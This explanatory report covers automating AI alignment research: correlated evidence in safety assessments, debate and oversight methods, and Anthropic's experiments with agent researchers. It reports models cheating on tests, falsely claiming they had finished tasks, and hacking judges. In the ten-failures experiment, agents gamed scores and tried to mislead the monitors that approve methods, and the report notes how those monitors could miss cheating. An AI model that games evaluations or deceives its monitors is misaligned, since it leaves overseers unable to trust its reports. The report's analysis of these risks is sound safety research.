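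An assessment can also be wrong even when every individual result is sound, because several results may be uncertain for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each present evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. All ten rely on the persona selection model, the idea that post-training selects which character a model plays. If that idea is mistaken, all ten papers lose much of their value.

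As an invented example, suppose that a model has a dangerous fault and that each of ten tests has a 20% chance of missing it. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that makes them all miss the fault, such as a clue that lets the model recognise a test, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%, roughly 500,000 times higher.

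| Tests in the illustration | Chance that every test misses the fault |
|---|---|
| 10 independent tests | About 1 in 10 million |
| 10 tests with a 5% chance of a shared flaw | About 5% |
| 100 tests with the same chance of a shared flaw | About 5% |
| 10 tests with that chance of a shared flaw, plus one test that can't have it | About 1% |

Adding 90 tests of the same kind achieves almost nothing, while adding one different test removes four-fifths of the risk.

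The same test results can therefore support very different safety assessments. Suppose the lab initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Agent N+1 has the fault, and the agent then passes all ten tests, which a model without the fault would always pass. The lab's estimate falls to about 1 in 88 million if it treats the tests as independent, but only to about 1 in 180 if it allows for the shared flaw.

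This calculation is easy because the illustration supplies the 5%. A real lab would have to estimate it and account for flaws that nobody has thought of. Some connections between studies are obvious, such as a shared interpretability technique. Others could appear suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned gradient hacking, which means manipulating how its own training changes it, every study that had assumed this was impossible would fail together.

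A reader of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* compared the problem to the pricing of complex credit products before 2008. Analysts estimated how likely loans were to fail together using data from a period in which house prices had only risen. Their calculations fitted that period but were badly wrong about the total risk once prices fell. The comparison is useful because the analysts needed someone to question their data, and better arithmetic would not have helped.

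Safety engineers sometimes use Bayesian belief networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These networks could help with the dependencies a lab knows about. A lab could also ask an agent to choose the few most important studies, which would leave fewer dependencies to trace, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice.

### Why AI errors may be harder to find

Human researchers make both kinds of mistake too, but the paper gives five reasons why AI systems' mistakes may be harder to catch. If so, AI research that has passed human review could contain more errors than comparable human work. The evidence is much better for some of these reasons than for others.

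The best-supported reason to expect misleading research is optimisation for approval. If a lab trains agents on people's ratings of their research, the agents learn to produce whatever reviewers like. On tasks that reviewers judge badly, training removes only the mistakes they notice. Current models already show something similar. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger tasks that are hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the labs' own reports. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples.

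Impossible tasks are an extreme case, and researchers caught these failures. The figures show that models will present bad work as good, but not that careful reviewers would miss it. But counts like these may be too low. When UK AISI looked for cheating in its own tests of frontier models, it called its results lower bounds because its monitor could have missed some attempts.

The outputs of copies of one model are almost certain to be correlated, because the copies share weights, training data and any biases in the reward model that trained them. It is less clear how much more correlated they are than the work of human researchers, many of whom have read the same papers and worked for the same few labs. But human groups work separately and have reasons to find fault with one another. Pfau, in a response to Leike, argues that this diversity, rather than any individual's good judgement, makes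 human science trustworthy. Asking another company's model to check the work should help, but probably less than asking an outside person, because the companies train their models on much of the same text.

The problem of volume is also easy to believe, given Clymer's example in which reviewers had less than two minutes per task. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2012 review of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too readily on automated advice, and expect rushed reviewers to miss more. Volume also makes shared flaws harder to trace. Ten studies form 45 pairs that might be connected, while 1,000 studies form 499,500, and a group of studies can depend on one another even when no two of them do. But a lab can control the volume by running fewer experiments and spending longer checking each one, if it is willing to give up some of the speed that made automation attractive.

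The evidence for unfamiliar mistakes is weaker. The paper's example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. A person would be unlikely to do this. Models can also pick up clues to a text's authorship that a human reviewer would never check. These examples show how unfamiliar mistakes could happen, but not how often they do or how often reviewers miss them. An odd mistake may stand out more than a familiar one, and once someone has noticed the file name, it is easy to check for, so the worrying mistakes are those that nobody has seen before.

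Arguments that people can't follow are the most speculative of the five. A solution for superintelligence might rely on concepts humans don't have, or on patterns an AI has learned from enormous amounts of data. People can sometimes trust reasoning they can't follow, as a mathematician might accept a proof too long to read if a computer has checked every step. But that works because proof is a crisp task, and no comparable program can check an argument that findings from one model also apply to a more capable one.

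### Why correction may come too late

Science often recovers from mistakes that a whole field shares. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves, and abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Being wrong for decades did no terrible harm, and good experiments eventually settled the matter. Psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, has corrected itself less reliably.

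Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because if a safety assessment is too optimistic, the lab could deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the error. Charlie Griffin, who contributed to the paper, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". Capabilities researchers have a safer final test. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that they can eventually measure progress by revenue, or even by the production of chips and electricity, while alignment researchers have only human judgement, which may be faulty.

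The risk also grows with the number of generations. If each generation's assessment had an independent 2% chance of being badly wrong, for example, the chance of at least one such failure over ten generations would be about 18%. A misaligned agent that passed its assessment would then help to assess its successor, which would reintroduce the problem of sabotage that the paper had set aside.

Others find the record so far more reassuring. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* observes that progress has been more incremental than some people feared, so researchers can learn from one model and improve the next rather than having to succeed on the first try. Anthropic's work on blackmail supports this, since the company found a narrow fix first and then a better one.

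But people could see the blackmail, and the model wasn't capable enough to do catastrophic damage. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write down their intentions or take obviously deceptive actions. This may not last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. Step-by-step correction is a good plan while mistakes are visible and survivable, but a lab may not know in advance which generation of models will be the first whose mistakes are hidden or catastrophic.

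### Generalisation from easier tasks

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to perform the hard fuzzy tasks reliably the first time. Training them directly on human ratings isn't enough, because people's approval of work on these tasks doesn't show that it is correct. One alternative is to train agents on related tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over.

For instance, a lab might want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. Nobody has a reliable way to grade such designs, but it is easy to grade an agent's predictions of the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that gets good at predicting might learn what drives a model's behaviour and then design better experiments, but it might just as easily learn only how models behave in those tests. The training is also limited by how well the tests measure honesty.

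The deeper problem is that the lab can't tell whether the skill carried over. To find out, it would have to judge the agent's experiments, which it couldn't do in the first place. The paper describes two possible solutions. Researchers could understand generalisation well enough to predict it, or they could find a better way to judge the hard task, which is the aim of scalable oversight.

A more casual hope is that models trained on enough checkable tasks will become good at all other tasks too. Supporters can point to writing, which models do well even though it has no clear right answers. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is easy to supervise, so developers could train models on it fairly directly. The essay *Benchmarking real work* offers weak evidence for their side. It says models seem to do worse on tasks that people grade by hand, though it calls this anecdotal. It also argues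 that benchmarks overstate ability because they favour tasks that are easy to score.

### Better oversight

The other remedy is to improve the judgements that agents learn from. A lab could choose and train its reviewers more carefully, or have agents mark the important decisions in their work. It could also use the Delphi method, in which experts give their estimates anonymously and revise them over several rounds. Bowkis and colleagues expect these measures to help but not to be enough, because human judgement has limits that no procedure removes.

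More ambitious methods break a hard question into easier ones. Debate, for example, can narrow a dispute between two AI systems to a single point that a person can judge. There is some evidence that this works. In an experiment described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories that the judges couldn't read. Judges were significantly more accurate and better calibrated after a debate than after hearing from one adviser. But the answer to a question about a story is usually somewhere in the text, while nobody can look up whether Agent N+1 is scheming.

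Bowkis and colleagues raise two problems with using such methods for safety assessments. First, some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to Agent N+1. Breaking up a question helps only if people judge the parts better than the whole, and the paper leaves open whether they do in alignment research. Second, the answers are hard to put back together, because debate was designed for claims that follow logically from their parts, whereas a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways.

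That second problem affects earlier work by some of the same researchers. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), including Irving, outlined how debate could support an argument that a system is safe. They hoped that a lab could combine debate with tests of behaviour and evidence from model internals. They wrote that combining "independent arguments" might produce a decent safety case even if each argument had flaws. The 2026 paper shows how much this depends on the arguments being independent. Debate and interpretability probably share fewer flaws than two behavioural tests do, so the earlier strategy is still sensible, but the lab would have to show that the two are different enough.

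Newer experiments with AI debaters have had mixed results. Pfau reports that training models on debate games made their proposals more accurate but also led to judge hacking, in which models exploit weaknesses in the judge. In a follow-up to another debate experiment, Pfau found that extra critics helped mainly because averaging over several made the judge's score more reliable. Looking for the most damaging criticism added little, except on one set of coding problems when the other side could also reply. If that holds more widely, debate may be better at cancelling out random errors than at exposing errors that a judge would naturally miss.

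Other aids target deception more directly. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studies using a lie detector to flag suspicious answers while people label training data. This could reduce the reward for deceiving reviewers, but it would not help when an agent believes its own mistaken conclusion, because the agent is not lying.

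Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using tests like Carlsmith's, in which non-experts tackle questions that experts can already answer, to measure how much an oversight method helps. In another test, one group of agents could hide errors in a collection of papers while another group helps people find them. This would show which errors each reviewing method misses, although planted errors may differ from accidental ones.

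To give people far less to read, an agent could regularly replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to carry the same information. A separate agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the new studies would be scored on how accurate its predictions were. But if all the original research rested on the same false assumption, the new studies could repeat that assumption and still get a high score.

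### Leike's case for optimism

Leike (2026) was more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved*, published four months before the paper. He admits that his team "haven't really made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks", despite working on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has reliable answers don't benefit much from reasoning. He still doesn't think this has to hold up automated alignment research.

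Leike argues that researchers have made a lot of alignment work measurable. They have PGR for scalable oversight, automated attacks for AI control, and automated auditing for the models a company sells. In automated auditing, one AI system tries to make the model misbehave and another judges the result. Where no measure exists, Leike would write a detailed marking guide and keep refining it until agents found it hard to exploit. For research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, he would collect training examples, or let agents try many things and filter the findings. He would also have agents repeat the most interesting experiments many times.

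These work well against random error but less well against shared error. If the same model repeats an experiment a hundred times, its random errors will tend to cancel out, but its mistaken assumption will remain, as in the hundred-test row of the illustration. A marking guide also catches only the faults its writers know to look for.

Leike's account of Anthropic's models offers a better answer. The models became much more aligned between May and November 2025, according to automated audits. Their ability to recognise tests was one possible shared flaw, since it could have distorted several kinds of evidence at once. The team used the internal workings of Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate the effect, then found and removed a dataset that caused much of this awareness. The resulting model was less aware of tests and also less misaligned. Leike concludes that the effect was minor compared with the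 improvement in alignment. A lab can therefore test whether a shared flaw explains its good results, at least when someone already suspects that flaw.

He also argues that the practical benefits don't depend on automating taste, because judgements of taste take up only a small part of researchers' time. When Opus 4.5 came out, alignment managers said in an informal poll that they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. Those managers valued AI highly as a helper, but Bowkis and colleagues don't object to agents that write code for people who then judge the results. Time spent is also a poor measure of importance here, since deciding whether the evidence is good enough to deploy a model might take only an afternoon.

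Pfau's response to the essay, which preceded the joint paper, was that agents make small judgements throughout their work, so people can't isolate the fuzzy parts and check those. Leike replied that most of these judgements don't matter much, and that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time and can steer agents away from errors that recur. His reply is reasonable for errors that people eventually notice. Small judgements are also fairly harmless if agents make them differently, but thousands of copies of one agent making the same judgement could push a whole body of research in one direction.

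### Other replies

One reader of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* thought the paper overstated the risk of false confidence. The reader argued that people who know AI research is unreliable will trust it less, so a million AI-written papers might change their minds only as much as a few thousand human-written ones, and the main harm would be lost productivity. Many researchers probably will trust it less, but distrusting each result separately is not enough. Suppose reviewers assume that each of the ten tests in the illustration misses the fault half the time. If they still treat the tests as independent, they will put the chance that all ten miss it at about one in 1,000, when it is really at least 5%. They would need to lower their trust in the tests as a group, and a lab under pressure to release a model has a reason to lower it only slightly.

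Another reader, who works on verifying physical AI systems, thought part of the problem was easier than the paper implied. Engineers in that field measure how many of the relevant situations their tests have covered and have methods for finding situations they forgot. These techniques turn some vague judgements into ordinary checks. The reader conceded that they don't help with combining correlated evidence, or with a system that behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

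Some people who are optimistic about the trend in alignment also oppose handing the research over to AI now. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment is improving but is not yet good enough for an automated researcher to take over the research, and lists dishonesty and reward hacking among the unsolved problems. Anthropic cited the paper in August 2026 when it chose to automate work on measurable alignment failures, which it considers comparatively safe to delegate.

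Pfau and Irving have since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that draws on UK AISI's alignment team and the research group Timaeus. They still want to automate alignment research, but with more theory behind it, so that people have firmer grounds for accepting or rejecting what agents produce. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* gives a target of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, roughly one to two times outside estimates of Anthropic's technical safety staff in 2025. Resolution's first funder, Coefficient Giving, has promised $108 million and up to $52 million more, depending on how well hiring goes and how much compute the work needs, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

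## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has published two experiments in which AI agents did alignment research largely on their own. In spring 2026, nine agents worked on training a strong model from a weaker model's labels, and scored about four times as high as two of the company's researchers. In August, teams of five agents reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models and outperformed ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. A computer can quickly score attempts at both problems, but most alignment research can't be scored this way. When Anthropic tested whether models could pick the better of two research proposals, the best model agreed with experienced researchers only 60% of the time.

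### Agents on the weak-to-strong problem

The spring experiment returned to the problem that the Superalignment team had studied in 2023. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a small open model as the teacher and a newer one about eight times its size as the student. The teacher labelled which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a task that had given the Superalignment team its worst results. Some of the labels were wrong, and the agents had to find a way to train the student that made up for the mistakes. The score was performance gap recovered (PGR), where 0 means no improvement on the teacher and 1 means a full recovery.

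Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, each in its own sandbox, and shared their findings and code. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours. Their work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

Many of the agents' methods were simple enough to explain. One estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, partly by prompting the untrained student with several different wordings to see which answer it favoured. It then trained the student on the corrected labels and repeated the estimate, reaching a PGR of 0.78. Another kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the student's internal representation of the data, and reached 0.75. Wen and colleagues say they understood and checked these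 methods in far less time than they would have needed to invent them.

The agents improved faster and finished with better results when each started from a different broad line of research. Without that, they soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. More detailed guidance hurt their performance in early trials. Agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps, and worse still when they had to pick from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

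The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 exaggerates the agents' advantage over people. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' 800. They were also tuning other people's methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Nobody knows what people would have achieved with the same time and freedom. The agents' much better score cost only slightly more than the human work, which would have come to about $16,800 at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its later experiment.

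The 0.97 is also probably too high. The agents could submit unlimited attempts and see the score each time, so they chose methods partly by their scores on the test itself. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the results "very early and tentative signs" that AI can automate AI research.

### Methods that failed elsewhere

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on two new tasks, checking answers to maths problems and checking code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on maths but failed on code because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which are much less accurate for code.

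Wen and colleagues then tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the margin of error. They suspect this was their own fault, because they had tried only the simplest way of asking the model which answer it preferred. But they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with. This is a serious limitation for Anthropic, because a method that works only on a small open model won't make future Claude models safer.

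The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. Some used accidental patterns in the data that gave away the answers, while others trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Some worked out a few of the hidden answers from small changes in the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked one, the agents found another. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

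Researchers usually catch such shortcuts by testing on somewhat different data. That didn't work here because the second set of data for the maths and coding tasks contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues concluded that later experiments should test the agents' methods on entirely separate datasets.

### Ten failures in small models

The August experiment had this protection from the start. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten alignment failures that researchers already know how to measure and gave each one to a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on repairing open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, much smaller than a leading commercial model. For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked a model with plenty of room to improve.

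Each team tried to raise its scores on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. The agents knew which benchmarks these were but never saw the questions. Another benchmark, hidden from the agents, tested the same failure in a different setting.

| Failure | Behaviour the agents had to reduce | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Questions with false assumptions and repeated pushback |
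| Jailbreaks | Helping with a disguised harmful request | A kind of attack the agents hadn't worked on |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool result | An agent that uses tools |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | New text-based games |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows to be false | New incentives to deceive |
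| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | Stories with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | Cases under European data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's real goal | Games that set reward against ethics |
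| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

Before the teams started, four other agents surveyed the published research and wrote up each useful method as a recipe. The five agents on a team then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped rising. Each of them repeated the same cycle:

1. The agent reads the survey, its own notes and the other agents' results, searches the web and ranks a few possible methods.
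2. It writes a short paper on the best one, giving the reasoning, the data and the training settings but no results.
3. Two monitors, one of them running the same Claude model, check that the code follows the rules and matches the paper.
4. The code trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a powerful Nvidia chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for the whole team.

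The agent wrote the paper before seeing any results, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. The rules also banned benchmark data and any training text from Claude or another larger model. With such text, an agent could have trained the small model to copy a better-behaved one, which would have been a poor test of the agent's research skill.

### How the scoring works

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

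gap closed = (result − baseline) ÷ (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before training, and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. A model that starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.8 has gained 0.2 out of a possible 0.4, so it has closed half the gap. PGR is calculated the same way, but the score it uses as the upper limit is usually well below perfect.

The team's overall score is the geometric mean of the gaps closed, which for two benchmarks is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together. If a method closes 0.5 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.1 on the other, the ordinary average is 0.30 but the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.22. If the second benchmark doesn't improve at all, the overall score is 0. The agents therefore had to improve on every benchmark, so a trick that suits only one of them was less likely to score well.

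A method also had to pass a capability check on general knowledge, school maths and following instructions, which stops an agent from making a model safe by making it useless. The check is loose enough that a drop of about 11 points can pass, because each subject has only 200 or 300 questions and a method is rejected only if the trained model's whole margin of error falls below the original's.

With the winning methods, instruction-following got worse in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if the methods had no real effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 attempts. Some of the runs started from the same model, so they aren't fully independent, but the loss is probably real. It matters most for jailbreaks and prompt injection, because a model that follows instructions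 less well may also follow harmful ones less often without being any better at recognising them.

### What the agents achieved

Scores rose for all ten failures. In each case, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, which the agents could not optimise. Chen and colleagues then applied a leading method for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original, and the improvement persisted.

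They also used Petri, an automated auditing tool that generates new situations for each test. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every audit. This is the best evidence in the study, since the researchers hadn't used Petri to choose the methods. Optimising a single benchmark did not produce a method that carried over to new tests, so the variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered a good deal.

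The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap, but two of the sycophancy runs that Chen and colleagues used for comparisons closed only 23% and 29%.

Most of the methods were variations on published work. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own better answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which shows a model two answers and trains it to favour one. Chen and colleagues also tried accepting only methods that another model judged to be novel. These methods scored as well or better, though in the Petri audits the novel method did worse on sycophancy and much better on power seeking. Careful work on familiar ideas may be most of what a lab needs to address known failures like these.

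### Agents compared with 28 researchers

For a human comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. The researchers had all worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea and use AI to search for papers and help with the writing, but the idea had to be their own. The 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues wrote the code for each idea and trained the model three times.

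The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

The agents could revise their ideas after seeing results, as often as time allowed, but the researchers could not. This difference could matter a lot on deception, where the best human idea and the agents' best method relied on the same principle, training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. Both also included examples to stop the model from simply contradicting everything the user says. The human proposal described its training settings as "starting values to tune", but the researcher who wrote it had no chance to tune them.

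Choosing the best of many attempts also favours the agents. Each team tested roughly 150 methods, so luck probably raised the highest score. If all 150 were equally good and random error typically moved a score by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. There were only about four human ideas for each failure, and each idea's score was averaged over three training runs, so the best would be less than 2 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and take the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct contest.

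| | Weak-to-strong experiment | Ten-failures experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Human work | Two researchers for seven days | 28 researchers, up to eight hours an idea |
| Agent work | Nine agents for five days | Five agents for up to 48 hours on each failure |
| Could people revise their methods? | Yes | No |
| Cost of an agent-hour | $22, including computing | $4, for use of the Claude model only |

Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost $4 an hour in model use. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher would earn for spending eight hours on a single idea. The $4 doesn't include the cost of the chips that trained the small models, which is probably much of the reason it is so far below the $22 in the earlier experiment.

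It also leaves out the human work of preparing the benchmarks. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to check that it measured the right behaviour. With four to six safety benchmarks for each failure, they must have read some 2,000 to 3,000 items, not counting those from benchmarks they rejected. A lab can reuse good benchmarks, so each new run requires less of this work. But benchmarks become less useful as models improve, and Chen and colleagues expect to need new ones suited to each model.

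### Whether the agents needed human ideas

Chen and colleagues also ran 30 teams that started from a human idea and 30 that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving the five agents on a team five different human ideas didn't help either. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents working on this sort of problem may not need guidance from experienced people.

The agents may still need human ideas, since both groups began with the same survey of published research, which people had written. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a trial on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, while removing internet access made no detectable difference. These results come from single runs, so they are only suggestive. The agents had probably already read most of what an expert could have told them, so a newer problem with few published papers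 would better test whether they need human guidance.

This may also explain why assigned directions helped in the weak-to-strong experiment. Those agents had no prepared survey, and their directions were broad suggestions meant to keep nine agents from all trying the same thing. The agents also ran on an older Claude model. The two results are therefore compatible, though neither study tested why they differ.

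### Cheating and how the monitors caught it

After each run, another monitor read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case random variation raised its score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor that approves methods. Some cases fell into more than one group.

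Chen and colleagues excluded all 39. Only one had ranked in the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. The safeguards therefore seem to have protected the main results from the detected cheating.

The true rate could be higher than 2.4%. The final reviewer was the same model as the agents it reviewed and may have shared their blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues warn about this kind of shared error. The agents' written reasoning also made some of their intentions obvious. Chen and colleagues say that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more strongly driven by its score could tamper with the evaluation or report only its best runs.

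### A weaker model trains its successor

In the main experiment, a strong model repaired much weaker ones. The staged handover requires each generation of AI to help align a more capable successor, which is harder. Chen and colleagues tried an early version of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an unfinished copy of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general index of capability. The copy had received some initial alignment training but lacked most of what Anthropic normally gives a model before release.

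Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not design new training methods. It had to deal with all ten failures together, and the researchers rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse, made the model more aware of being tested, or made it more likely to refuse harmless requests. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% in the Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

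This result is impressive for so little data, but Anthropic's alignment training has to prevent many more problems than the ten in the study, so it does not show that one agent nearly reproduced that training in a weekend. The researchers also used Petri both to choose the winning solution and to measure how good it was, so the 65% has the same upward bias as the score of the best of 150 methods. In the main experiment, Petri was an independent test. They also did not check whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model may well go through.

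### Choosing between research proposals

Agents that can test 150 methods in two days don't have to be good at guessing which will work, but researchers do when their experiments take months or when no experiment can settle their question. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this ability in models by asking them to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

They started from 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to people on Anthropic's fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions might have led to these proposals, and the researchers added some questions of their own. Claude then wrote 135 new proposals in response to 45 of the questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. They discussed their scores in pairs and could then change them. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals.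 In each pair, a researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other and was strongly confident.

Researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5 was only just better than guessing. Baig and colleagues could not distinguish any other model from chance, including Claude Opus 4.8, whose agents had outperformed the 28 researchers in the other experiment.

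Some of the models' trouble may be easy to fix. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, in which both answered the same question. On same-question pairs, models tend to prefer the proposal that answers the question more directly, although they are instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points. More time to reason raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% to 60%, though most of the other models did not benefit in the same way.

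Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only strongly confident judgements made after discussion, and to 77% when they also required a clear difference in score. So the researchers were reliable mainly on the easier cases. They disagreed most often because they had different expectations about the results, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal.

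In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that only the people had talked to each other. One of the researchers conceded that it would be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of people who have had a discussion. Another reader calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. That seems right, since someone deciding how to spend the next four months would normally read the earlier papers first.

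A more basic limit is that the benchmark measures agreement with the researchers, and nobody carried out the 50 proposals to see which were good. A model that disagreed might occasionally have been right. This limit is hard to avoid because even a finished project in this field may not show whether its idea was good.

### From measured failures to open-ended research

Wen and colleagues question whether AI researchers need good taste. They argue that if only the final result matters, trying a wide variety of ideas may be enough, because simple ideas often work better than elegant ones. Their results support this for problems with a quick and reliable score, but the argument depends on fast tests. If each method in the August experiment had taken a day to test instead of about half an hour, a team of five agents could have tried only ten in 48 hours, and choosing the right ten would have mattered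 a lot. Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time. They warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities.

Evidence from other kinds of research suggests that models can learn some of this judgement. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a test in which a model chooses between two directions partway through a long task, before it sees which one worked. A model trained on such choices gave better advice on new tasks, and an agent that followed the advice succeeded 33.7% of the time instead of 14.6%. This method needs a record of how each choice turned out. A lab could build one from the agents' experiments, since the agents log both failures and successes, but it couldn't build one for a question such as whether a future model is likely to scheme.

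Models are worse at producing a good plan from scratch. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers people later published in four research areas. The models often picked the same subjects as human researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. When experts judged the proposals without knowing who had written them, the AI's fell furthest behind on their chances of success, and the ones that resembled no human paper did worst of all. This suggests that the models' unusual approaches were not generally good ideas that people had missed.

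In the August experiment, people had also done much of the open-ended work before the agents started. They decided which ten failures mattered, what counted as an example of each, and which benchmarks could be trusted. In Anthropic's blackmail project, somebody first had to think of testing for blackmail, and then suspect that a gap in the training caused it. Agents might have done the next part very well, by trying hundreds of training datasets to see which lowered the rate of blackmail. Chen and colleagues say that their agents can do nothing about a failure that has no benchmark. They propose training a model to predict the next generation's new failures from the records of earlier generations, though that would work best for failures that resemble the old ones.

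If agents working on the weak-to-strong problem found a general way to train a strong model from unreliable labels, a lab could use it on fuzzy tasks, where people supply the labels. Wen and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing the problem, and it is the best argument that success on measurable tasks could lead to progress on fuzzy ones. But calculating PGR requires correct answers, both to grade the strong model and to measure how well it would have done if trained on them. Nobody has correct answers for a fuzzy task, so the lab would have to trust that a method that worked on chatbot preferences also works there. So far, the agents' methods have had mixed results even when moved from one measurable task to another.

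## OpenAI's automated research intern

While Anthropic gave its agents specific alignment problems, OpenAI is trying to automate AI research as a whole and expects that the resulting system could also work on alignment. In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman said it was plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

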